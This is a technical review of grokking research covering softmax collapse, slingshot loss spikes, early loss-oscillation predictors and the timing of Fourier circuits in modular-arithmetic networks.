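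In float32, the gradient on the correct logit becomes zero when the margin, defined here as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong ones, exceeds about 16.6. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, where the correct one has a logit of 9 and the other two have logits of −9. The true gradient is about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ on the correct logit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ on each of the others. In float32, the gradient on the correct logit becomes zero while the other two remain nonzero, so training can still push the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up.

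Margins get this large because a network that has fitted its data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, the updates after fitting pointed largely in the same direction as the existing weights. The cosine similarity between them was up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 means exactly the same direction).

The paper tested how collapse affects training on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and collapse began later when the softmax used the more precise float64 format. When 40% of the addition table was used for training, collapse began before test accuracy had improved at all.

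In a further test, the team removed the gradient on the correct logits in a network that was already generalising, starting at epoch 6,000. Its test accuracy stopped improving. However, the intervention was rough because it multiplied the correct logits by zero, which also changes the gradients on the wrong ones.

### Two fixes with different effects on the delay

The paper's first fix, StableMax, replaces exp(x) in the softmax with x + 1 when x is zero or more, and with 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. These functions change much more slowly than the exponential, so large logits no longer cause the rounding error. On tasks including modular addition and sparse parity, networks that had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax grokked without weight decay, and their weight norms rose substantially as they did.

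The second fix, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g − (θ · g / θ · θ) × θ.

A transformer trained with this change to stochastic gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 iterations. On addition, a network trained with ⊥Grad reached perfect training and test accuracy at almost the same time, and did so sooner than with the best weight decay the team tried.

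Rounding errors can explain why some networks never generalise, but they do not explain the whole delay, because networks with StableMax still grokked late. ⊥Grad nearly removed the delay, which suggests that logit growth causes much of it. If so, training during the plateau mainly increases the network's confidence in answers it already gives.

### Slingshots as a rounding effect

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* suggests that slingshots might help by pulling a network out of collapse, but leaves open whether collapse causes them. Liu and colleagues found that it did cause them in their runs. When they kept the weights in float32 and computed only the loss in float64, the spikes disappeared.

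The proposed cause of the spikes is an imbalance in the gradients. On each example, the gradients on the logits should sum to zero, but after collapse only those on the wrong logits remain. The last-layer weights, averaged over all answers, then drift away from the average feature vector. This drift pushes the features in the opposite direction, which speeds up the weights' drift, so both grow exponentially under the paper's assumptions. Subtracting the mean gradient from every logit's gradient restores the zero sum, and this also removed the spikes.

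The growth is uneven, and eventually the margin on some examples falls back below the threshold. The gradient on their correct logits then returns at about 10⁻⁷, after a long period in which gradients averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Adam's running averages have adapted to the smaller gradients. With the settings in the paper, the first step after the gradient returns is

0.001 × (1.46 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0004.

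Typical updates before the spike were about 0.00001. At the spike, the measured updates clustered near +0.0004 and −0.0004, as the calculation predicts, and the loss rose to roughly the level of random guessing.

The step size matters more than Adam itself in causing the loss spikes. Adam's largest possible multiplier is the learning rate divided by ε, which was 100,000 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. When they switched to plain gradient descent after the loss had reached zero, with a learning rate equal to that multiplier, the loss spiked at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network then failed to recover. A larger ε prevents spikes because it lowers the multiplier, which is only 100 at an ε of 10⁻⁵.

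These results count against high curvature as the original cause. With the softmax loss, curvature approaches zero as the probability on the correct answers approaches 1. Liu and colleagues also trained a narrow network whose loss oscillated early in training and spiked late. Switching to float64 removed only the late spikes. The peak in curvature that Thilak and colleagues measured may therefore result from the gradients returning.

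Rounding probably does not cause every late instability, though. In one experiment, Thilak and colleagues normalised the last-layer weights and the features, then divided their cosine similarity by a constant, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, every logit lies between −10 and 10. With 96 wrong answers, the margin cannot exceed about 15.4, which is too small for collapse. Training on division was still unstable at this temperature.

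### Do the spikes help?

Barron and colleagues provide a cleaner test than changing ε. They rewrote the loss so that the computer never adds the small terms directly to 1. The gradient on the correct logit then stays accurate far beyond the old threshold, and the spikes disappear with the optimiser's settings unchanged.

On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and corrected losses gave similar results until about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. A spike then cut accuracy to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy with the corrected loss rose smoothly to 85%.

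Spikes were also harmful in networks with weight decay. On addition modulo 31, all five networks with the corrected loss generalised sooner than their counterparts without it. The comparison below gives mean test accuracy in float32 for different values of ε.

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax loss | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Corrected softmax loss | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
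| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Standard loss with the mean gradient subtracted | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

Subtracting the mean removes the spikes, but with 31 possible answers it restores only 1/31 of the gradient that the correct logit should receive. Networks can therefore train without spikes and still fail to generalise, because most of that gradient is still missing.

Barron and colleagues also explain why the default ε causes spikes in these runs. Weight decay stops the margin from growing when the gradient has shrunk to roughly ε times the decay strength times the size of the weight. Because the gradient shrinks as exp(−margin), the margin settles near ln(1/ε). The margin therefore settles near 18.4 for an ε of 10⁻⁸, just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, and near 16.1 for 10⁻⁷, just below it. This calculation does not apply to Thilak and colleagues' sweep, because the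 margin keeps rising without weight decay.

In the division runs, by contrast, test accuracy rose with the spikes. Barron and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit to a normalisation layer before the output, which rescales the features to a standard size. Larger weights before this layer leave the logits unchanged but make each later step smaller relative to the weights. A spike that inflates those weights therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate. Alternatively, the spike may help by restoring gradients that collapse had removed.

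Repeating the division run with the corrected loss would show whether the spikes help the network generalise. If test accuracy still rose, they would be a side effect. If it stayed low, one could then lower the learning rate by hand to test the first explanation.

### Grokking without slingshots

Varma and colleagues object that most of their networks grokked without slingshots, and without the loss oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues use as a predictor. Varma's team used AdamW, so a network can generalise without its adaptive optimiser becoming unstable. The spikes were probably absent because the team trained in float64. Barron and colleagues list Varma's team among those that used float64 to avoid these rounding problems.

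Thilak and colleagues had themselves trained networks that generalised without slingshots. With weight decay, their networks generalised quickly and the slingshots disappeared, although the loss was still somewhat unstable. With the normalised last layer and a temperature of 0.25, a network trained stably on division and still generalised late. They suggest that keeping the norms from growing uncontrollably may matter most.

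Grokking does not require an adaptive optimiser either. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with one hidden layer by plain gradient descent, using the whole training set at each step and no weight decay. Trained on 49% of the addition table modulo 97, the network fitted the training data first and generalised much later. Its weight norms started to grow when it began to generalise, but they did not show the large increase that Thilak and colleagues had seen.

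Gromov used squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs. Softmax collapse can't occur either, because there is no softmax. AdamW and momentum still made the network generalise sooner and from less data, so adaptive optimisers can help for reasons other than slingshots.

This result may not extend to deeper networks. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise when trained with squared error and no regularisation. Grokking also did not occur in the paper's experiments with the softmax loss and plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, because many updates became too small to change the stored weights. Dividing the learning rate by the size of the gradient led to some generalisation, until collapse stopped it.

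Instability is not necessary for grokking in general. Networks grok without it when they are trained with weight decay and precise arithmetic, when a normalised last layer limits their logits, or when a shallow network trains on squared error. Instability could still be a cause in deeper networks that use Adam with a small ε, the softmax loss in float32 and no weight decay. In these networks, softmax collapse can stop learning before the network finds the rule, and a spike in the loss can restart learning.

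## Predicting grokking from oscillations in the first training steps

Slingshots begin only after a network has fitted its data. Notsawo and colleagues looked for a related sign much earlier in training. They claim that certain oscillations in the training loss during the first few hundred steps mean the network will probably generalise if it is trained for much longer.

An early sign of grokking would save a lot of computing. Networks grok only at some learning rates, decay strengths and dataset sizes, and a run that will never generalise can look just like one that will generalise later. In a blog post about the work, Notsawo and colleagues recall that with small training sets they sometimes waited more than 100,000 epochs for any sign of generalisation. If 400 steps were enough to judge a setting, testing 100 settings would take 40,000 steps, compared with a million if each were trained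 for 10,000.

### Two heat maps

The team used a two-layer transformer about the same size as Power and colleagues' network, with 128 numbers to represent each symbol and four attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input). They trained it to add modulo 97 and to compose permutations of five objects. The 120 possible permutations make 14,400 ordered pairs. By default, they used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 1, and trained on the whole training set at each step.

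To test the prediction, they trained networks over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. They then plotted two heat maps over this grid, one of test accuracy at step 10,000 and one of how much the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. The two maps looked similar when half the table was used for training, as they did at other training fractions. They conclude that early oscillation can serve as a proxy for later grokking.

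In the team's example run on half the addition table, the first 400 steps cover the whole period when the network was fitting its training data, plus the start of the plateau.

### Turning a loss curve into one number

In the Fourier transform of the loss curve L(t), let F(ω) be the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Its energy is |F(ω)|². The spectral moments add up this energy over all frequencies, with more weight on fast waves as n grows:

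m_n = ∫ ωⁿ |F(ω)|² dω.

Notsawo and colleagues use the term spectral signature for any measure of oscillation that comes from this spectrum. Their main candidates are three quantities that Hjorth introduced in 1970 to describe recordings of brain activity:

- activity = m₀, the total energy
- mobility = √(m₂ / m₀), a typical frequency
- complexity = √(m₄ / m₂), which is meant to show how closely the curve resembles a pure sine wave

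Hjorth's definition of complexity divides the last expression by the mobility, so a pure sine wave has a complexity of exactly 1. Without that division, the result is the wave's frequency. The error does not affect the heat maps, which show activity.

By Parseval's identity, the total energy is the same whether one adds it up over time or over frequencies:

∫ L(t)² dt = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω,

apart from a constant that depends on how one defines the transform. If the curve averages zero, activity is therefore proportional to its variance. A training loss is always positive and mostly falls, so one has to remove its average and its downward trend before activity says anything about oscillation.

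Two invented loss series show why. One falls smoothly (4, 3, 2, 1) and the other zigzags (4, 2, 3, 1), but both average 2.5. After subtracting the average, the only frequencies left in a four-step series are one cycle every four steps and one every two.

| | Smooth series | Zigzag series |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Loss minus the average | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
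| Activity (sum of squares) | 5 | 5 |
| Energy of the slow wave, 0.25 cycles per step | 4 | 1 |
| Energy of the fast wave, 0.5 cycles per step | 1 | 4 |
| Mobility, in cycles per step | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The two energies add up to 5 in each column, as Parseval's identity requires. Both series have the same activity, because they contain the same four values and variance ignores their order. Removing the slow wave separates them, giving the smooth series an activity of 1 and the zigzag series an activity of 4.

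A high-pass filter removes slow waves and keeps fast ones. Notsawo and colleagues write that they use a low-pass filter to remove constants, linear trends and smooth curves, but a low-pass filter would keep those components. In the example, it would give the smooth series an activity of 4 and the zigzag an activity of 1, which ranks them the wrong way round. The abstract also describes the signature as the amplitude of the "low-frequency components" of the loss.

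This may be only a wording mistake, but the choice of filter could change what the heat maps mean. Suppose the loss follows 4.6 × exp(−t/50), falling from the level of random guessing to about 0.01 by step 300. Over 400 steps, this smooth fall has a variance of about 1, and a steady wave with an amplitude of 0.1 adds only 0.005. If the filter left the trend in, activity would almost entirely reflect how the network fitted its data. A loss that fell half as fast would have a variance of about 1.4, so the slower network would appear to oscillate more.

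That reading would also fit a result the team cites in support. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, and their results suggested that networks generalise better when the early phase of optimisation is harder. Slow early progress is one form of difficulty, and it doesn't require oscillation.

(Manir and Rupa mention a different use of frequencies, in which amplifying the slow components of the gradients speeds up grokking. That changes the training itself, whereas the spectral signature only measures it.)

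### Bouncing across a steep valley

Notsawo and colleagues suggest that the loss oscillates because the network is moving through a valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. For a small step of size ε along the gradient G,

change in loss ≈ −ε‖G‖² + ½ε² GᵀHG.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. The first term is the decrease in loss from going downhill, and the second is the increase from overshooting. The loss rises when the curvature along the gradient exceeds 2/ε.

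With a step size of 0.1, that limit is 20. In a direction with a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1, so the network lands on the opposite side, slightly higher up. Along the floor, where the curvature might be 0.01, the network meanwhile covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step, so halving that distance takes about 690 steps.

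If the curvature stayed at 21, the loss would keep climbing. It can fall again only if the bounces carry the network to a region of lower curvature. The team points to two known effects of this kind. In a "catapult", a large learning rate raises the loss early in training until the weights reach a flatter region. At the "edge of stability", the curvature grows during training to about 2/ε, and the loss then rises and falls over short periods.

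In this account, the plateau is the time the network spends in a valley of solutions that fit the training data but not the test data. A small training set slows progress along the valley. The account does not explain why oscillation should indicate that the valley leads to a generalising solution, since a network in a steep valley with no exit would also bounce between its sides.

Another difficulty is that the transformers were trained with AdamW, so the plain gradient descent picture may not explain their oscillations. The limit of 2/ε also does not carry over directly, because Adam rescales each weight's step. Notsawo and colleagues illustrate the valley with the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable optimiser test whose minimum lies in a narrow curved valley. Plain gradient descent swung from side to side and progressed very slowly, while Adam and similar methods reached the minimum.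 The team therefore writes that the problem for adaptive methods is now local minima rather than steep valleys. On a second test function, which has many local minima, none of their optimisers found the lowest point.

The team expected early oscillations to matter because Thilak and colleagues had seen slingshots and grokking occur together. But early oscillations and these later spikes can have different causes, as they did in Liu, Cao and colleagues' narrow network, so the spikes' link to generalisation gives little reason to expect early oscillations to have one.

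### What the landscape looked like

Notsawo and colleagues looked for a valley by plotting the loss along straight lines through the space of possible weights. For a network trained on 30% of the addition table, they drew a line through its starting weights and its weights just after grokking. The training loss had two low points on this line, but the test loss was low at only one of them. The team infers that the network sits at the other low point during the plateau and generalises when it escapes. With 80% of the table, the plots also showed two low points, and the network reached the better one sooner.

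How rough the landscape looks depends on the direction of the line. The team saw no obstacles along random directions. They warn that such plots reduce hundreds of thousands of dimensions to one. Training also does not follow a straight line, so a barrier on the line does not show that the network had to cross one.

The team tracked the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which don't depend on choosing a line. These are the curvatures in the most and least upward-curving directions. For most of training, the largest was high and the smallest was close to zero, as expected in a steep valley with a flat floor. At slingshots, the curvature changed abruptly and the smallest eigenvalue became negative, so the surface curved downwards in at least one direction. These measurements support the valley picture for the later stages of training, but they don't show that the same thing causes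 the oscillations in the first 400 steps.

More than 98% of the variance in the weights' path lay in two directions, which the team takes as a sign that training happens in a space of few dimensions. But weight decay could account for much of this, because weights that all shrink by the same proportion move along a straight line. At the default settings, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about 37% of its starting value over 10,000 steps.

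The direction of the weights also changed very little between steps, except at slingshots, which the team describes as lazy training. But thousands of small steps can add up to a large change in features, so small changes per step do not show that training was lazy in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

The team also intervened in training by clipping the gradient, scaling its norm down to a set threshold η whenever it was larger. This made the spikes smaller and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it. Drastically lowering the learning rate had much the same effect.

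Large spikes are therefore not necessary for generalisation in these networks. It is less clear whether they help, because clipping limits every large gradient, including any that would have moved the network towards the rule without a spike. Some spikes also remained near the final solution. Clipping gradients only during the first 400 steps would be more relevant to the prediction. If the oscillations shrank and test accuracy at step 10,000 stayed the same, the oscillations would be a symptom of a favourable setting, not a cause of generalisation. They could still be useful for prediction, but only when nothing suppressed them.

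### Generalisation time against training data

Notsawo and colleagues also fitted a formula for the step t₄ at which test accuracy first reaches 100%:

t₄(r) = a × r^(−γ) + b,

where r is the share of the table used for training. They credit the prediction of this form to Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022). For addition, the fitted constants are γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ and b = 1,442.63. For permutations, they are γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10⁶ and b = 0.

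The team defines r as a fraction, but the constants only make sense if r is in percent. For addition, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ steps with r = 0.3 and about 5,600 with r = 30. The times below are calculated from the printed constants with r in percent, and are not measurements.

| Share of the table used for training | Addition modulo 97 | Permutations of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97,000 steps | 54,000 steps |
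| 30% | 5,600 steps | 33,400 steps |
| 50% | 1,500 steps | 18,300 steps |
| 80% | 1,400 steps | 10,500 steps |

The exponent of 7.73 is hard to compare with the value of about 2 in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* because of the constant b. Near 30%, a 1% relative increase in the data cuts the time for addition by 5.7%. Near 50%, the same increase cuts it by only 0.4%, because the power-law term has shrunk to about 80 steps. A single power law without a constant, fitted across this range, could have an exponent anywhere between about 0.4 and 5.7.

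The formula for permutations conflicts more seriously with earlier work. It predicts that cutting the training share from 27% to 26% raises the time to generalise by less than 5%, but Power and colleagues measured a rise of 40 to 50% for each percentage point cut in this range. The two teams used different training settings, and the formula applies only above some minimum share, which may be above 27%. If so, the formula doesn't cover the range where the time grows fastest.

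The team stopped training any network that had not generalised 1,000 steps after the time the formula predicted. With half the addition table, the cutoff would be at about step 2,500. Their own example run on half the table generalised thousands of steps later, so they would have counted it as a failure under this rule. The formula describes settings already known to work, and networks trained at other learning rates can take much longer to generalise. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge that a run they stopped might still have generalised.

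This formula estimates a time from the amount of data, unlike the spectral signature, which uses the loss curve and does not estimate a time.

### What a match between heat maps can show

The evidence for the signature consists of the plots of test accuracy against activity and the resemblance between the heat maps. The team reports no error rate, sets no activity threshold above which to expect generalisation, and holds back no runs to test the prediction, so it is hard to tell how useful the signature would be. If 70 of 100 settings led to generalisation, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time, and a signature that was right 75% of the time would add little.

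The paper also leaves open the direction of the relationship. Its abstract links oscillation to grokking, but the team later writes that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative. They found generalisation mostly at low learning rates and with weak decay. They add that high learning rates increase oscillation without directly leading to grokking, and suggest that this extra oscillation tends to appear late in training. Because the correlation could be positive or negative, the direction chosen needs to be tested on a separate set of runs.

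A larger problem is that each point on the heat maps has its own learning rate and weight decay, which affect both the early loss curve and the chance of generalising. The two maps could therefore vary together even if activity contained no information beyond these settings, which the experimenter already knows. One check would be to predict generalisation from the learning rate and weight decay alone, then see whether adding activity improves the prediction. Another would be to repeat one borderline setting with many random seeds. If activity still separated the seeds that generalised from those that didn't, the settings could not explain the difference.

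*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* has a similar problem because its control runs have weight decay switched off. A measure that separates the control runs from the grokking runs could be detecting only the difference in weight decay.

The 10,000-step limit also affects the labels, because a network that would have generalised at step 12,000 counts as a failure. Lower learning rates generally need more steps, so part of the map of final accuracy must show how fast networks learn rather than whether they can. For permutations, the fitted formula predicts generalisation in under 10,000 steps only when more than about 83% of the table is in training. The limit would therefore miss most eventual successes on that task, at least at the settings behind the formula.

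Intermediate accuracies are ambiguous too. If half the addition table is used for training, a network with 50% accuracy might have learned only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. In some of the team's addition runs, accuracy paused near the percentage of the table used for training before it reached 100%.

Finally, the team counts every run that generalises as grokking, even if there was no delay. A network trained on 80% of the table may learn the training and test questions almost together and still count. In the blog post, Notsawo and colleagues note that how late generalisation must be to count as grokking is a matter of choice. The distinction matters little to an engineer deciding whether to continue a run, who wants the network to generalise either way. But a researcher looking for settings that produce a long plateau would need the signature to separate delayed generalisation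 from the ordinary kind, and the heat maps do not show whether it can.

### Stronger wording and no direct replication

The claim became firmer over time without new evidence. In the body of the original paper, Notsawo and colleagues conjecture that the early loss "can hint" at upcoming grokking. In a shorter abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they write that certain oscillations "forecast grokking in extended training". *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), which has the same first author, cites the 2023 work as having answered the question of whether grokking can be predicted "in the affirmative".

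A forecaster that relied on oscillation would miss runs like those of Varma and colleagues, most of which grokked without it. Oscillation could still be a useful positive sign if few oscillating runs failed to generalise, but judging that requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs that never generalise for which the forecaster predicts grokking.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It compares several ways to forecast grokking across 466 runs. Howe describes the spectral signature as "a scalar whether-classifier", a single number that predicts whether grokking will happen but not when. Howe includes an oscillation feature from Notsawo and colleagues as a baseline but reports no separate score for it. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%, so the oscillation feature also failed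 there if Howe tested it on that set.

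## Does the generalising circuit grow before test accuracy rises?

Loss curves measure only the quality of a network's outputs, and researchers who have examined the weights disagree about when the generalising circuit forms. Merrill and colleagues describe grokking on sparse parity as a "sudden switch" to a sparse subnetwork, whose neurons begin to grow only slightly before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues argue that on modular addition the circuit grows through most of the plateau in test accuracy. If they are right, a suitable measurement could detect progress thousands of steps before test accuracy rises, whereas a sudden switch would leave little to detect until the end.

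### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained transformer adds modulo p. It places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle, so that adding a number becomes turning by an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

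sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these values over a few frequencies.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At k = 1, the cosines for 3 and 5 are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, which is also the cosine for the number 1. The last identity then gives these scores:

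| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 above the closest wrong ones with one frequency, but 3.5 above every wrong answer with all three, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer. With a single frequency, the gap shrinks as p grows, and would be about 0.0015 for p = 113.

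Nanda and colleagues' main network, trained on addition modulo 113, used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of waves at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with that sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the directions in the last hidden layer that carry these waves raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer equal probability.

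### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues calculated two further losses at earlier checkpoints of the same run. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies and a constant in the logits, to see how well the generalising circuit would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and kept everything else, to see how well the network could fit its training data without that circuit.

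The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the table with a weight decay of 1. Its training divided into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

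The excluded loss is the best evidence that the generalising circuit grows before test accuracy rises. During circuit formation, the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, so the key waves must be contributing more to fitting the training examples. Test accuracy stays low until weight decay removes the memorising circuit.

Nanda and colleagues say the circuit forms "well before" grokking, which is true in the sense that the network was already using it, but the circuit was unfinished. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and the weights did not become much more concentrated on a few frequencies until then. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the two losses to other group operations, such as composing permutations, and found the same phases, though they partly overlapped. Grokking again came during cleanup, after the restricted loss had started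 to fall.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) also supports the view that the circuit grows early, using a different test on modular addition. It refitted a readout to the network's hidden features at successive points in training, using only the training data. The refitted readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, and the training loss varied by less than 8% over this period. The features were therefore already good enough to generalise while the network was still combining them badly.

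### Frequencies compete within each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the waves back to the random starting weights. Any list of weights is a mixture of waves, so each neuron starts with a little of every frequency. In their two-layer network with 512 neurons, trained on the full addition table modulo 23, each neuron ended with a single frequency.

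The analysis assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs. Squaring a wave doubles its phase (the point in the cycle where it starts), so a neuron's output wave reinforces its input wave most when the output phase is twice the input phase. How fast a frequency grows depends on the cosine of the mismatch, which training gradually reduces. Larger waves also grow faster, so the frequency that starts large and well aligned outgrows the others in the same neuron.

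In this analysis, the starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates, but it assumes from the outset that the weights are waves. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data. In the addition table, raising one number by 1 shifts all the answers by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. This explains why training favours waves on this task.

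He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2, which delayed generalisation. All the frequencies in a neuron grew during memorisation, at different speeds, so the network fitted its data with a rough version of the wave solution. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest kept growing, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

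In this account, the generalising waves start growing before the plateau, in the same neurons that memorise. The weight norm was still rising as the test loss dropped, but in Nanda and colleagues' network it fell throughout circuit formation. So a falling norm is not a reliable sign that the circuit is forming.

The run is a limited test of late generalisation, though, because with 75% of the table in training, the network can answer about three quarters of the test pairs just by ignoring the order of the two numbers.

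### Hidden progress on parity

Gradual growth also occurs on tasks other than addition. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found it on sparse parity, the task on which Merrill and colleagues based their account. The networks in the 2022 paper showed no visible progress for most of training and then learned the rule abruptly. If they had been searching at random, some would have succeeded early, but none did in a million runs. Training time depended mainly on a network's starting weights and little on which examples it saw.

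Barak and colleagues explain the steady progress through the gradient at the start of training. Suppose the right answer is the product of two bits in a string of five, and a single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights at 1. With the loss −(right answer) × (output), averaged over all strings, a gradient step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. The neuron can't compute the product by itself, but its gradient already differs between the relevant bits and the others. This difference shrinks as the string gets longer, so a network needs many steps to build on it.

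To reveal this progress, the team tracked the largest change in any weight since training began. This change grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently when the labels were random.

Steady progress can still end abruptly. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, one for each relevant bit. If all the relevant weights start at 1 and k is 3, each follows

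w(t) = 1 / (1 − t),

where t is time in suitable units. The weight is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Nothing special happens at t = 0.9, but on an ordinary plot the curve looks almost flat until about then. They prove that, for long strings, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

These results do not settle what happens on the plateau in grokking. Barak and colleagues' main evidence of hidden progress comes from experiments that used new examples at every step, so there was no training set to memorise, and training accuracy stayed low too. They did also see grokking when they reused a small training set.

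### An early signal is weak evidence

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows how easily an early signal can mislead. An earlier version of the paper, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, reported that many neurons settle on the same frequency before a network groks modular addition, and described this as a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. Sivasankar has since withdrawn both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed weight decay but did not directly change the extent to which neurons shared a frequency.

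In the new experiments, all 179 runs that grokked had fitted their training data first, and on average fitting came before synchronisation. Anything that changes while a network fits its data will therefore precede grokking, whether or not it is related to the generalising circuit.

Sivasankar's new test avoids this problem by reading the same neurons in several ways. It uses modular multiplication, which becomes addition if one writes each number as a power of a fixed base and works with the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 with exponents 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and gets 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, the same as 12. A network that multiplies with waves will therefore show clean waves only if one lists the numbers in order of their exponents.

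Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activity over all questions with the same answer, then found the strongest frequency in the resulting list of averages. A network counted as synchronised once enough neurons shared a frequency for 500 steps.

| Modulus | Synchronised before grokking, answers listed by exponent | Synchronised before grokking, ordinary order | Mean lead when listed by exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
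| 59 | 19 of 20 runs | 1 of 18 | 1,960 steps |
| 97 | 17 of 19 runs | 1 of 11 | 1,237 steps |
| 113 | 13 of 20 runs | 0 of 18 | 405 steps |

The totals leave out runs that never synchronised. Listing the answers in ordinary order makes the neurons appear to organise after grokking, but listing the same activity by exponent usually shows organisation beforehand. Part of this difference in timing comes from the threshold, because untrained networks already score higher in exponent order. But when Sivasankar required an equal rise from each starting level, organisation still appeared earlier in exponent order in at least 16 of 20 runs for every modulus.

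The organised neurons may not be the ones that matter most. In an earlier run on addition, removing the measured layer lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The time of synchronisation also correlated only weakly with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

### Structure that forms after grokking

Some changes inside a network come mostly after test accuracy has risen. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the table of numbers that represents the input symbols. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the table uses. If four directions have equal strength and the rest have none, the effective rank is 4.

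In a small network trained on addition modulo 59, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. In the fastest runs it fell from about 50 to about 7. Most of the remaining fall took at least 10,000 further steps. In a transformer, the rank at grokking was only about 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

Measuring the embedding's rank only at grokking can also miss differences between networks that emerge later. Truong held the weight norm fixed at several levels. At the lowest level, the rank fell only from 46 at grokking to 42 at the end of training, whereas at the next level it fell from 48 to 12.

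The timing depends on the network's design. In a transformer without normalisation layers, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking. With normalisation layers, the figure was 25%. Truong used few random seeds for this comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction is clear enough to show that the timing varies between networks.

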